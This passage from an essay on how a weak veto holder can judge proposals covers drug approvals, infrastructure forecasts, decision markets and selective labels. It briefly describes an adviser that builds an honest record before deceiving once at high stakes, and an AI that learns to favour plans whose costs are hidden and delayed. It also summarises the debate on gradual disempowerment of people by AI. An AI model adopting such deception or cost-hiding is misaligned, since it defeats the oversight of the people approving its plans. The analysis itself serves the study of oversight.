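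In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. We cannot tell from one outcome whether the specialists judged the danger better or everyone was lucky.

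In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival. They accept that any gains in knowledge might be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but argue that even such gains could save an enormous number of lives. Such forecasts could help a government decide whether to prepare for a pandemic next winter, but would help much less with a constitution meant to last a century.

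A record of small predictions is also weak protection against an adviser who plans to deceive once, when the stakes are high. Such an adviser gains trust by answering hundreds of minor questions honestly and well, so their record looks the same as an honest adviser's until the decision that matters.

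## Policies whose effects come late or are spread thin

A veto holder can learn from an earlier decision only if its results arrive before the next one. Suppose a government approves one large reform a year, and each takes 15 years to show whether it worked. The government will have approved 14 more reforms before it learns whether the first one worked. If all 15 depend on people working longer when their pensions are smaller, and people don't, the first result will come too late to stop the other 14.

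Waiting for the result solves this problem if the status quo is tolerable. A city can put off building a museum until it sees how a similar one does elsewhere, but a patient with advanced cancer cannot wait five years for a trial to finish.

Judges who can't wait for the outcome that matters often use a surrogate measure, an early, observable quantity that stands in for it. A school system, for example, might look at test scores instead of pupils' later earnings. The judge needs to know that when a treatment or policy improves the surrogate, the outcome improves too. A surrogate can predict the outcome without meeting this condition. Fever is a sign of how ill someone is, but a drug can lower it and leave the infection untouched. Checking that the condition holds takes past cases in which somebody measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

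### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more expertise than most veto holders, but its record with surrogate measures shows that even an expert has trouble judging effects that come late. Since 1992 its accelerated approval scheme has let companies sell drugs for serious conditions before anyone knows whether the drugs help patients live longer or feel better.

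As Naci, Shahzad and colleagues explain in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025), the company has to show an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, the surrogate may be the share of patients who respond to treatment or the time before the disease gets worse. The trials the FDA sees are often small and often have no comparison group, and patients and doctors usually know who is getting the drug. The company then has to run confirmatory trials while the drug is on sale.

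Naci and colleagues followed 90 indications (uses of a drug for a particular cancer) that the FDA approved in this way between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them (30%) and no such benefit for 30 (33%). For the other 33 (37%), the effect on survival was still unknown, mostly because the trials had no comparison group or had not run long enough.

Some drugs improve patients' quality of life without extending survival. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* counted both kinds of benefit for 46 indications approved from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the drugs had improved survival or quality of life for 20 indications (43%) and neither for 19. The other seven had no results yet.

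These figures don't show that the FDA should have refused the drugs. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, about 76,000 extra years of life. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain, while 41 of the 90 indications added no life and four shortened it. A regulator who required proof that drugs extend survival would have kept out many that don't, but patients would have waited longer for the three that helped most. The extra spending was about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts commonly treat as good value.

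Waiting longer after approval adds little evidence about whether a drug extends survival. Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, examined 77 confirmatory trials of drugs that the FDA had moved from accelerated to regular approval. By the time of that conversion, 25 had shown longer survival, while the other 52 again relied on surrogate endpoints. Over about five more years, a survival benefit emerged for seven of those 52. Once a drug has regular approval, its maker has little reason to pay for a trial that might produce an unfavorable result, so the missing evidence is not collected.

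Negative results also tend to come later than positive ones. In the six breast cancer indications that Naci and colleagues studied, provisional status lasted 16 months on average when the drug lengthened life and 36 months when it did not, so more patients received the drugs that didn't help. The evidence available at the start may also be getting weaker. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, studies without a comparison group supported 12.9% of all cancer drug approvals in 2006–2010 and 37.2% in 2021–2025.

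Better measurement can fix much of this. The FDA can require trials that measure survival, set deadlines and withdraw drugs that fail. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reports that the typical time before a failed drug left the market fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over the study period. But cancer drugs are an unusually favourable case. They have three advantages that a pension reform lacks: everyone agrees on what survival means, the results come within a few years, and the regulator can compare patients who got the drug with patients who did not.

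### Forecasts for railways, roads and dams

A government that approves a new railway cannot count the passengers until trains are running, perhaps ten years later, so it relies on the proposer's forecasts of costs and benefits. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared such forecasts with results for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, built between 1927 and 2013. Average costs exceeded the forecast for all eight types of project, by 24% for roads, 40% for rail and 85% for dams. Railways also attracted 34% fewer passengers than forecast, while the benefits of roads, bridges and power plants came fairly close to the forecasts on average. The forecasts did not improve over the 86 years.

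These errors can turn a good investment into a bad one. Suppose a railway's forecast benefits are twice its costs. If its errors match the averages, the true ratio is

2 × 0.66 / 1.40 ≈ 0.94,

so the railway returns less than it costs. A road with the same forecast, a 24% overrun and accurate benefits would still return about 1.6 times its cost. Flyvbjerg and Bester call cost-benefit analysis worse than worthless, which seems fair for many railways but too harsh for roads.

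Bent Flyvbjerg blames the approval process as well as the forecasters. In *Survival of the unfittest* (2009), he argues that the worst projects get built. He says that promoters gain by understating costs and overstating benefits, so governments end up choosing "the projects that look best on paper" (quoted in Melbourne Urbanist, *Why do the worst infrastructure projects get built?*, 2011).

But approval would favour optimistic forecasts even if every forecaster were honest, as Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge. Suppose ten towns each propose a tram line, and each line would return 1.2 times its cost. The towns' forecasts are right on average, but random errors give them a standard deviation of 0.3. As with the best of ten drafts, the highest forecast will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, or 1.66. A government that funds that line will expect a return of 1.66 times the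 cost and get 1.2. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend punishing forecasters who are badly wrong, and investors have sued some, including over a Sydney toll tunnel that went bankrupt after fewer than half the expected cars used it. Such penalties discourage lying, but they don't stop governments from choosing projects whose forecasts are too high because of honest errors.

The size of the errors is open to question. Flyvbjerg and Bester used every project for which they could find reliable figures, not a random sample. They think the true overruns are larger, because badly managed projects are less likely to publish their results. Only 327 projects had figures for both costs and benefits, although repeating the tests on those gave similar results. Benefits were usually measured in the first year of operation, a surrogate for later benefits that may undervalue a line whose use grows slowly.

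The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured against. Flyvbjerg and Bester use the forecast at the time of the decision to build. Estimates often rise as engineers work out the details, so measuring from the later construction contract would show smaller overruns. The earlier forecast is the right baseline for a veto holder because it is the one they approved.

In the economist Albert Hirschman's more hopeful theory, planners underestimate benefits as well as costs, and the two errors roughly cancel. This happened with Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs were 45% above forecast and benefits were 90% above. But in the 2021 data, unexpected benefits did not make up for the overrun in about 80% of projects.

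Flyvbjerg's main remedy is reference-class forecasting, which Britain and Denmark have made compulsory for some public projects. It has three steps:

1. Find a large group of similar projects that are already complete.
2. Divide the actual costs and benefits of each by the forecasts.
3. Correct the new forecast by the errors that were typical of the group.

If a railway's promoters forecast costs of £1 billion and benefits of £2 billion, adjusting for the average errors in forecasts for past railways gives costs of £1.4 billion and benefits of £1.32 billion. A cautious minister could assume a larger cost overrun, such as one that only a fifth of past railways exceeded.

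This correction is useful to a weak veto holder because it requires no knowledge of tunnels or timetables. But it is the same for every railway, so the minister cannot use it to judge which of two is better. Promoters who expect the correction can also make their forecasts even more optimistic to offset it. And it requires dozens of completed projects of the same kind, which a government does not have when it considers a new constitution or a law on a new technology.

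### Effects too small to see

A policy's effects can also escape notice because each person feels very little of them. Suppose researchers compare people who live under a policy with an equal number who don't. As in the test for a better adviser, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (now in either direction) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which here gives the figures 1.96 and 0.84. If the policy shifts the average by d standard deviations, the number of people they need in each group is

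n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

The formula divides by d², so an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many people to detect. A study with 1,570 people in each group would detect an effect of 0.01 only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would report an effect when there is none.

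An effect of 0.01 standard deviations can still matter a great deal. If annual incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, that effect is £200 a year. Most people would not notice losing £200 over a year in which their pay, rent and heating bills also changed, but across 50 million adults the loss would total £10 billion a year.

Governments hold tax and health records on millions of people, so they can often find 157,000 for each group. But most policies apply to whole towns or regions, where people share an economy, schools and weather, so their results are correlated. If each town has 1,000 people and the correlation within towns is 0.01, researchers need about 11 times as many people (1 + 999 × 0.01), or 1.7 million in each group.

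More data also doesn't remove bias. If the towns that adopt a policy were already 0.02 standard deviations richer than the others, a huge study will measure that difference very precisely, and researchers may attribute it to the policy. Better measurement therefore helps with effects that are spread thin only when the comparison is fair, and under a national policy there may be nobody to compare with.

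### Tracing an effect back to a decision

Voters judge policies by their own experience rather than by running studies. In 1990 the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold set out the conditions under which they can do this. Pierson (1993) summarises them in *When Effect Becomes Cause*. The effect must be visible, so that people notice it and ask what caused it. It must also be traceable, meaning that people can link it to a government action and link that action to somebody they can credit or blame.

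Concentrated effects are more visible than scattered ones. Homeowners who live near a toxic dump talk to each other and soon discover they have the same problem, but people who lose part of a disability payment may never meet anyone else whose payment was cut.

How easily people can trace an effect to a policy depends largely on how many steps lie between the two. A steel producer can see what a tariff does to profits, but a shopper who pays more for a washing machine is unlikely to think of trade policy. Delay adds steps because more can happen in between. A complicated history also makes it hard to know whom to blame. When American savings banks collapsed at great public expense, so many laws had shaped the rules that taxpayers could hardly tell which politicians were responsible.

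Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, tested the theory on two American job programmes from the 1930s, both championed by Democrats in Congress. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) hired people itself and paid them with government cheques. The Public Works Administration (PWA) paid private firms, which then hired the workers. The PWA admitted that people in the factories supplying its projects had no way of knowing where their wages came from. Counties at the 90th percentile of WPA spending moved towards the Democrats by about 1.5 percentage points more than counties at the 10th percentile, while PWA spending had no detectable effect on votes.

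The two programmes differed in other ways, including size, although Hamel found the same pattern when comparing only school buildings in California. Hamel also cites evidence against the theory from a study in which governors who introduced a tax credit for low earners gained votes, even though most recipients of such credits do not think of them as coming from the government. Hidden benefits therefore sometimes win votes, but the job programmes suggest that voters often miss them.

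The proposer can choose how traceable a policy will be, which makes the veto holder's job harder. Pierson notes that policymakers prefer designs whose benefits are early and obvious, and whose costs come late and through many steps. An AI system that learns from which of its plans people approve could develop the same preference. The veto holder can refuse plans unless the proposer states who will bear the costs, when, and which minister will answer for them. This makes it easier to assign blame, but it doesn't make a loss of £200 a year easier to notice.

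### Many acceptable steps

Even a veto holder who judges every proposal correctly can end up with a result they would have refused. Suppose a parliament protects a forest of 1,000 square kilometres and would reject any bill that cut it by more than 5%. Over 20 years it passes 20 bills, each removing 3% of the remaining forest. The forest shrinks to 1,000 × 0.97²⁰, or about 544 square kilometres. Every bill passed the test because the parliament measured each cut against the forest left by the previous bill, not against the original 1,000 square kilometres.

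Patience makes this worse because it gives time for more bills. The remedy is to measure losses from a fixed starting point. If the parliament had decided at the start never to give up more than 10% of the original forest, it would have refused the fourth bill.

A fixed limit works for a forest because anyone can add up square kilometres. It is harder to apply when one bill weakens the audit office, another lets ministries keep records secret for longer, and a third shortens parliamentary debates. These changes have no common unit and may do serious harm only in combination. Twenty bills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody is likely to examine every combination. The bills may also go to different veto holders, and then nobody is asked to approve the combined change.

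### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future to AI in this way, without any AI system seizing power. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content.

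If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less need to listen to its citizens. The systems also affect one another. For example, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers use their money to influence the law. Each step can look sensible to whoever approves it.

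The loss could be hard to see because living standards might rise at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which people have plenty of money from investments or state payments, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions about what the economy produces. In a worse version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

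Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the economic part of this argument. Davidson argues that people will still own the companies and machines when wages disappear, so the income will go to them, and that governments can tax any income AI systems earn. He expects this to concentrate wealth and power in a few people rather than take them from everyone. He also doubts that the leaders of a few states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument require either AI systems that don't do what people want or a small group that ends up with power. He adds that handing decisions to AI systems that serve people's interests could be an improvement.

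Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends the money. But English kings did not lose their power through small steps that nobody noticed, since Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the pressures that speed the process up, not the people who would resist it. Societies have often changed course when a new technology frightened or angered them. That history is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance could still come too late or fail.

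Davidson similarly argues that a sudden takeover leaves no time to respond, while people can study a gradual problem and deal with it as it develops, with better AI to help them. That works if people notice the problem, agree on its cause and still have the power to act. Arnold's conditions suggest that people might not notice the problem or agree on its cause, since the effects would be small for each person at first and would come through many steps. People would also be losing the power to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems, people could lose control in amounts too small to detect until they had already given up their authority.

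*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to measure the process by checking real conversations with AI for signs that people are coming to believe false things or act against their own values. It does not count taking an AI system's advice as a problem in itself. This method may reveal harm to individual users, but a ministry could hand its decisions to AI one at a time without any of its staff having a conversation that shows these signs.

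A government could instead track a measure such as workers' share of national income, which Kulveit and colleagues say has been about 60% in the United States for over a century. It could decide now how far the share may fall before it stops approving further automation. But the share is only a proxy for people's influence, and AI has never replaced most human work, so there is no past case to show how closely the two move together. Waiting for one would mean letting people lose the influence that the limit was supposed to protect.

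## Decisions whose worth depends on what would otherwise have happened

Some decisions have results that are quick and easy to see but still don't show whether the decision was right. Suppose a government cuts a payroll tax, and unemployment falls from 6% to 5% within a year. The official figure is 5% whether unemployment would otherwise have fallen to 4.5%, in which case the cut did harm, or risen to 7%, in which case it did a great deal of good.

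Statisticians call what would have happened under a different decision the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a policy as the difference between two outcomes,

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c),

where u is a person, a town or a country, t is the policy, and c is the alternative to it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same u, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one.

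In everyday life, people deal with this by assuming that things would otherwise have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch caused it, because the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had already been flickering by itself, they could not be so sure. Unemployment is like the flickering light because it changes every year for many reasons.

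Waiting does not solve this problem as it does when a result is only delayed. In 15 years the government will know a great deal about how the economy did with the tax cut, but it still won't be able to observe directly how the economy would have done without it. A proposer can take advantage of this. For example, if an adviser warns that refusing a plan will cause a recession and the veto holder approves the plan, nobody will ever see whether the warning was true.

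### When success looks like waste

Prevention is especially hard to judge because nothing happens when it works. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read "00" as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing these programs. When the year 2000 began, very little went wrong.

Sceptics of the work to fix the year 2000 computer problem pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and also had few serious failures. Defenders replied that programmers had found and fixed many real faults, and that countries which did little had often bought software that its makers had already repaired. Some programs that nobody had fixed did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results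 from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

Programmers could check whether a single program needed its Y2K repair by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and watching whether it failed. But nobody could test how much damage all the unrepaired programs would have done together, or how cheaply companies could have fixed them after they broke. So the repairs clearly prevented some failures, but the quiet New Year does not show that they were worth the money.

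Nobody can observe what would have happened without nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. Supporters of deterrence credit the fear of retaliation, which they say made leaders cautious in crises such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that memories of the Second World War would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. Others credit luck, and cite false alarms that could have led to a launch.

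Years of peace are only weak evidence that a deterrent works. Suppose a rival would attack in any given decade with probability 5% if a country had no working deterrent and 1% if it had one. A peaceful decade then has a probability of 95% without a working deterrent and 99% with one, so observing such a decade multiplies the odds that the deterrent works by only about 1.04. Observing four multiplies the odds by about 1.18. Historians can also look for evidence in the rival's archives, but these usually open decades later, and leaders may have misdescribed their reasons.

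A minister who refuses to pay for the deterrent in this example will look prudent 95% of the time, because the decade will pass peacefully and the country will have saved the money.

### How voters respond to disaster spending

Voters face the same difficulty when they judge how well a government has prepared for floods and storms. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied voters' responses using records from nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. For each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, they compared the vote for the president's party with disaster damage and federal spending in the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and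 $195 million on preparedness, while disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year.

Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, rather than with other counties, because places that flood often may also vote differently. They removed changes that affected the whole country, and allowed for the amount of damage and the party's previous result in the county.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that increasing relief nationwide by 1%, or about $122 million over four years, would win about 4,500 extra votes, at roughly $27,000 each. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimate was slightly below zero.

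Yet preparedness spending appeared to be very good value. When a county received more of this spending than it did at other times, it suffered less damage in the following election cycle. A 1% increase cost $6.7 million and reduced damage by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within four years. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevents about $15 of damage when later cycles are included, with the later savings discounted for interest and for the gradual decay of the defences.

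The true return could be far from $15. The reported margin of error for the 0.105% implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first four years alone, though even the bottom of that range is more than the dollar spent. The $15 is also an average, so if governments carry out the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will prevent less damage than the earlier ones did.

Healy and Malhotra could estimate how much damage preparedness had prevented because they had thousands of counties to compare. Without such a comparison, a resident of a town that stayed dry cannot tell whether a new flood wall kept the water out or the river never rose high enough to reach it.

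Voters may have ignored preparedness because they could not see what would have happened without it. Healy and Malhotra list this as a possible explanation but do not test it, and they found some support for a different one. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness spending if it were paid directly to them.

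There is also some evidence that voters can notice prevention. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. It also involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote changed by 1.9 points more in the party's favour in these communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. Evidence from Germany supports the finding about relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that help after the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote in affected areas by about seven points, and that about a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election.

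A disaster elsewhere can show people what might happen without protection. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% of the vote, and the campaign's ballot argument cited Katrina. The effect may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern, although that question was narrower.

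### What randomised trials restore

Holland's "statistical solution" to the missing outcome is to give up on the effect for one unit and estimate the average over many:

average effect = average of Y(u, t) − average of Y(u, c).

A randomised trial assigns a policy to one of two groups by chance. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so the group without the policy shows what would have happened to the other group without it. A minister who does not understand why a reading scheme works can still compare the average scores of 100 schools that used it with those of 100 that did not.

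Randomized trials work for policies that a government can repeat many times and apply to some units but not others, and whose effects don't spread between units. Job training may not meet the last condition. Suppose 200 people are looking for work, employers have 100 vacancies, and a trial trains half of the people at random. If 60 of the trained people and 40 of the others get jobs, training seems to raise employment by 20 percentage points. But the extra jobs that trained people got would otherwise have gone to the others. If the government then trains all 200, there are still only 100 vacancies, so employment doesn't rise.

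A new constitution fails the other conditions because a country adopts it once and as a whole. The same is true of joining a currency union or changing nuclear strategy.

When nobody can run a trial, a veto holder might ask experts to predict what the result would be. In a 2018 study, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 incentives and messages would affect online workers' performance on a simple typing task. The average forecast tracked the results closely and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts did better than non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but no better at ranking them.

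A later trial was less encouraging. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 programmes for getting people to exercise, with about 61,000 members of a gym chain, and outside forecasters failed to predict which programmes would work best. Averaging many experts' answers is sensible, but their success on one kind of task may not carry over to another. A minister would also need past trials of similar policies to know how far to trust the average, and there are none for a new constitution.

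### Bets on each option

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system of government that would produce forecasts for decisions that happen only once. Elected representatives decide how to measure national welfare, and people bet on how high it will be. One market takes bets on welfare if a proposed policy becomes law, and another takes bets on welfare if it does not. The policy becomes law when the markets clearly predict higher welfare with it. The organisers then cancel the bets in the other market and return the money.

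A weak veto holder would gain a lot from such a system, since comparing two prices takes no knowledge of the subject. People who understand the plan have a reason to bet, and those who bet without understanding it will lose money. But the price in each market is a forecast of welfare given that the government chooses that option, which can be very different from the welfare that the option would cause.

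Suppose a bank rescue is under discussion, and there is a 50% chance that a financial crisis is coming. An index of national income will end up as follows:

| | Crisis coming | No crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rescue | 90 | 108 | 99 |
| Without the rescue | 80 | 110 | 95 |

The rescue raises the index by 10 in a crisis and lowers it by 2 otherwise, so on average it raises the index by 4. But the finance ministry has information that traders lack. It will approve the rescue 90% of the time if a crisis is coming, and only 10% of the time if not. Traders know this, so they expect an index of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 108 = 91.8 if the rescue goes ahead, and 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 110 = 107 if it does not. Both forecasts are accurate, but the first is 15.2 lower mainly because governments tend to rescue banks when times are bad, not because the rescue lowers national income.

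*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that it still applies when market prices determine the decision. In one example, traders bet on two coins, and the organisers will toss only the coin with the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. Coin A is the better choice to toss, but a trader who expects others to find out which way B lands does better by betting on B. If B lands heads, its price will rise and the early buyer will win. If it lands tails, its price will fall, the organisers will toss A instead, and the buyer will get a refund.

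Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up this market and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B a day before closing. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the site's newsletter, the price of B rose to about 90%.

Hanson agrees that such prices are biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias comes from information that appears after traders set prices but before somebody decides. In Bailey's market, the final price, set after the truth about coin B came out, led to the right choice. A government could therefore announce exactly when it will decide, then act on the prices at that moment. It could also let officials with inside information trade, so that the prices would already reflect what they know.

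*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that traders can create the bias without any officials. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would waste money, but if traders believe that the market approves such things only when the economy is strong, they will expect high welfare if the statue is built. That can push the price with the statue above the price without it, so the statue gets built. This seems a real danger when each trader knows only a little about the economy. It is less clear how often traders would settle on such a belief, and the essay has little evidence from practice.

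The essay's closest example is a set of markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s, in which staff traded on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them. Features with low and middling prices turned out much worse than those prices implied. The essay suggests that traders may have taken the decision to test a feature as a sign that the feature had some merit. But some of the markets covered features that customers never saw, which could also explain the result.

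### Letting chance decide some of the time

Randomizing the decision solves the problem in a decision market for the same reason as in a trial. If a coin toss determines whether the bank is rescued, the decision gives no evidence about whether a crisis is coming, so the two prices should be 99 and 95.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a less demanding version, in which the government randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to correct the forecasts for not adopting a policy, but thinks it may leave some bias in the forecasts for adopting one. A reader asked whether this would work only if the bets were conditional on the decision being random. The bank example suggests so. If a coin toss replaces the ministry's judgment 5% of the time, and traders cannot bet on those cases separately, the apparent loss from the rescue falls only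 from 15.2 to 14.2. If the organisers cancel every bet except those where the coin decided, the bias disappears.

But cancelling nearly all the bets makes it cheaper to manipulate prices. The essay on the bronze bull describes a hypothetical bad contractor who bets heavily that the country will do well if it gets a government contract. The coin decides 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, the organisers cancel the bets, and officials choose the option with the higher price 80% of the time. The contractor therefore wins the contract with its bets cancelled 79.2% of the time. It can lose its stake only when the coin picks it, which happens 0.5% of the time, so it could stake up to 158 times the value of the contract and still expect to break even.

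Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe a rule that makes honest betting worthwhile even when the organisers cancel most bets. To see why people might otherwise lie, suppose a government will pick the option with the higher forecast chance of success. The forecast is 60% for option A, which an expert thinks is right, and 40% for option B, which the expert knows should be 55%. The market pays people for how much they improve the Brier score of the forecast for the chosen option.

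- If the expert honestly moves B to 55%, the government picks A, the organisers cancel the bets on B, and the expert earns nothing.
- If the expert moves B to 61%, the government picks B. The expert can then expect an improvement of 0.15² − 0.06² = 0.0189, so lying pays and the government gets the worse option.

Under the rule that Wang and Pfeiffer set out, every option has some chance φ of being picked, and the organisers multiply the payments for that option by 1/φ. Since φ × (1/φ) = 1, the expected payment equals the improvement, however small φ is. An honest forecast for B now earns 0.15² = 0.0225 on average, more than the lie earns.

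Larger payments also give other traders more reason to correct the bad contractor's price. But somebody has to fund these rare, very large payouts, and the traders have to be willing to wait for them. The forecasters must also believe that the government will carry out a randomly chosen option even when it thinks that option is worse.

This is easy to believe when little is at stake. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the method to choosing which scientific studies to repeat, where a simple rule would give every study a 5% chance and multiply the payments by 20. Repeating an unpromising study wastes some money, while carrying out an unpromising war plan could kill millions of people. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) discusses paying people to forecast observable proxies instead. Their payment then doesn't depend on the choice, so the government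 can always pick the better option. But the veto holder has to find a proxy that tracks the outcome, which is as difficult as it is with surrogate measures for drugs.

### Refused proposals produce no results

A veto makes the missing outcome harder to deal with because the veto holder's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. Suppose a committee reviews 100 proposals, approves 80 and refuses 20. Eight of the approved proposals do harm, so the committee knows that 10% of its approvals were mistakes. Its records can't show how many of the refused proposals were sound. If all 20 were harmful, it made no false rejections, but if all 20 were sound, it turned away 20 of the 92 sound proposals, or 22%.

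The committee is also likely to become too strict, since only its harmful approvals give it a visible reason to change.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem and have studied it mainly in decisions about bail. A judge who releases a defendant before trial learns whether they return to court. If the judge refuses bail, no one learns whether the defendant would have returned, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes as being "blind to the counterfactual". *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives another example, a bank that never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

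An algorithm can have the same problem. If its developers train it on released defendants, it learns only from people a judge considered safe enough to release, so its predictions may be badly wrong for the people judges detain.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a partial remedy. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains, they used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each see 100 similar defendants:

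| | Released | Released but missed their trial |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |

For every 100 people, the lenient judge released ten more than the strict judge, and four more missed their trial. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge released, about six of the extra ten came back to court. The strict judge therefore detained about six people who would have returned if released, and learned this only from a colleague's cases.

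Researchers can test an algorithm in a similar way. They have it select for detention the ten riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released, then count how many of the other 80 missed their trial. If fewer than 14 did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge, who also released 80 people. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from cases in New York City that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

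The comparison can't show what would have happened if the ten people whom the lenient judge also detained had been released. Sometimes every judge detains a certain kind of defendant. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Researchers have tried to fill in these missing outcomes by assuming that if judges consistently refuse to release a defendant, the release would have gone badly. This may be reasonable when the judges know something that the records leave out. But if the judges all make the same mistake, the filled-in outcomes will repeat it.

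Judges often know more than the records contain, such as how a defendant behaved in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can then draw only partial conclusions unless they make further assumptions. *Robust Design and Evaluation* therefore gives a range of possible values instead of a single figure. The committee with 20 refusals could do the same. If it assumes that refused proposals were at least as likely to be harmful as approved ones, at least two of the 20 were harmful, and it turned away at most 18 sound proposals. That range is wide, but knowing it would keep the committee from assuming that it had made no false rejections.

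These methods suit a research funder or a planning office, where several reviewers handle many similar cases. A funder could assign applications to its panels at random and compare the results of strict and lenient panels. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new AI system usually come from the decisions that people hope to improve. The new system's proposals may also differ from anything in the old records.

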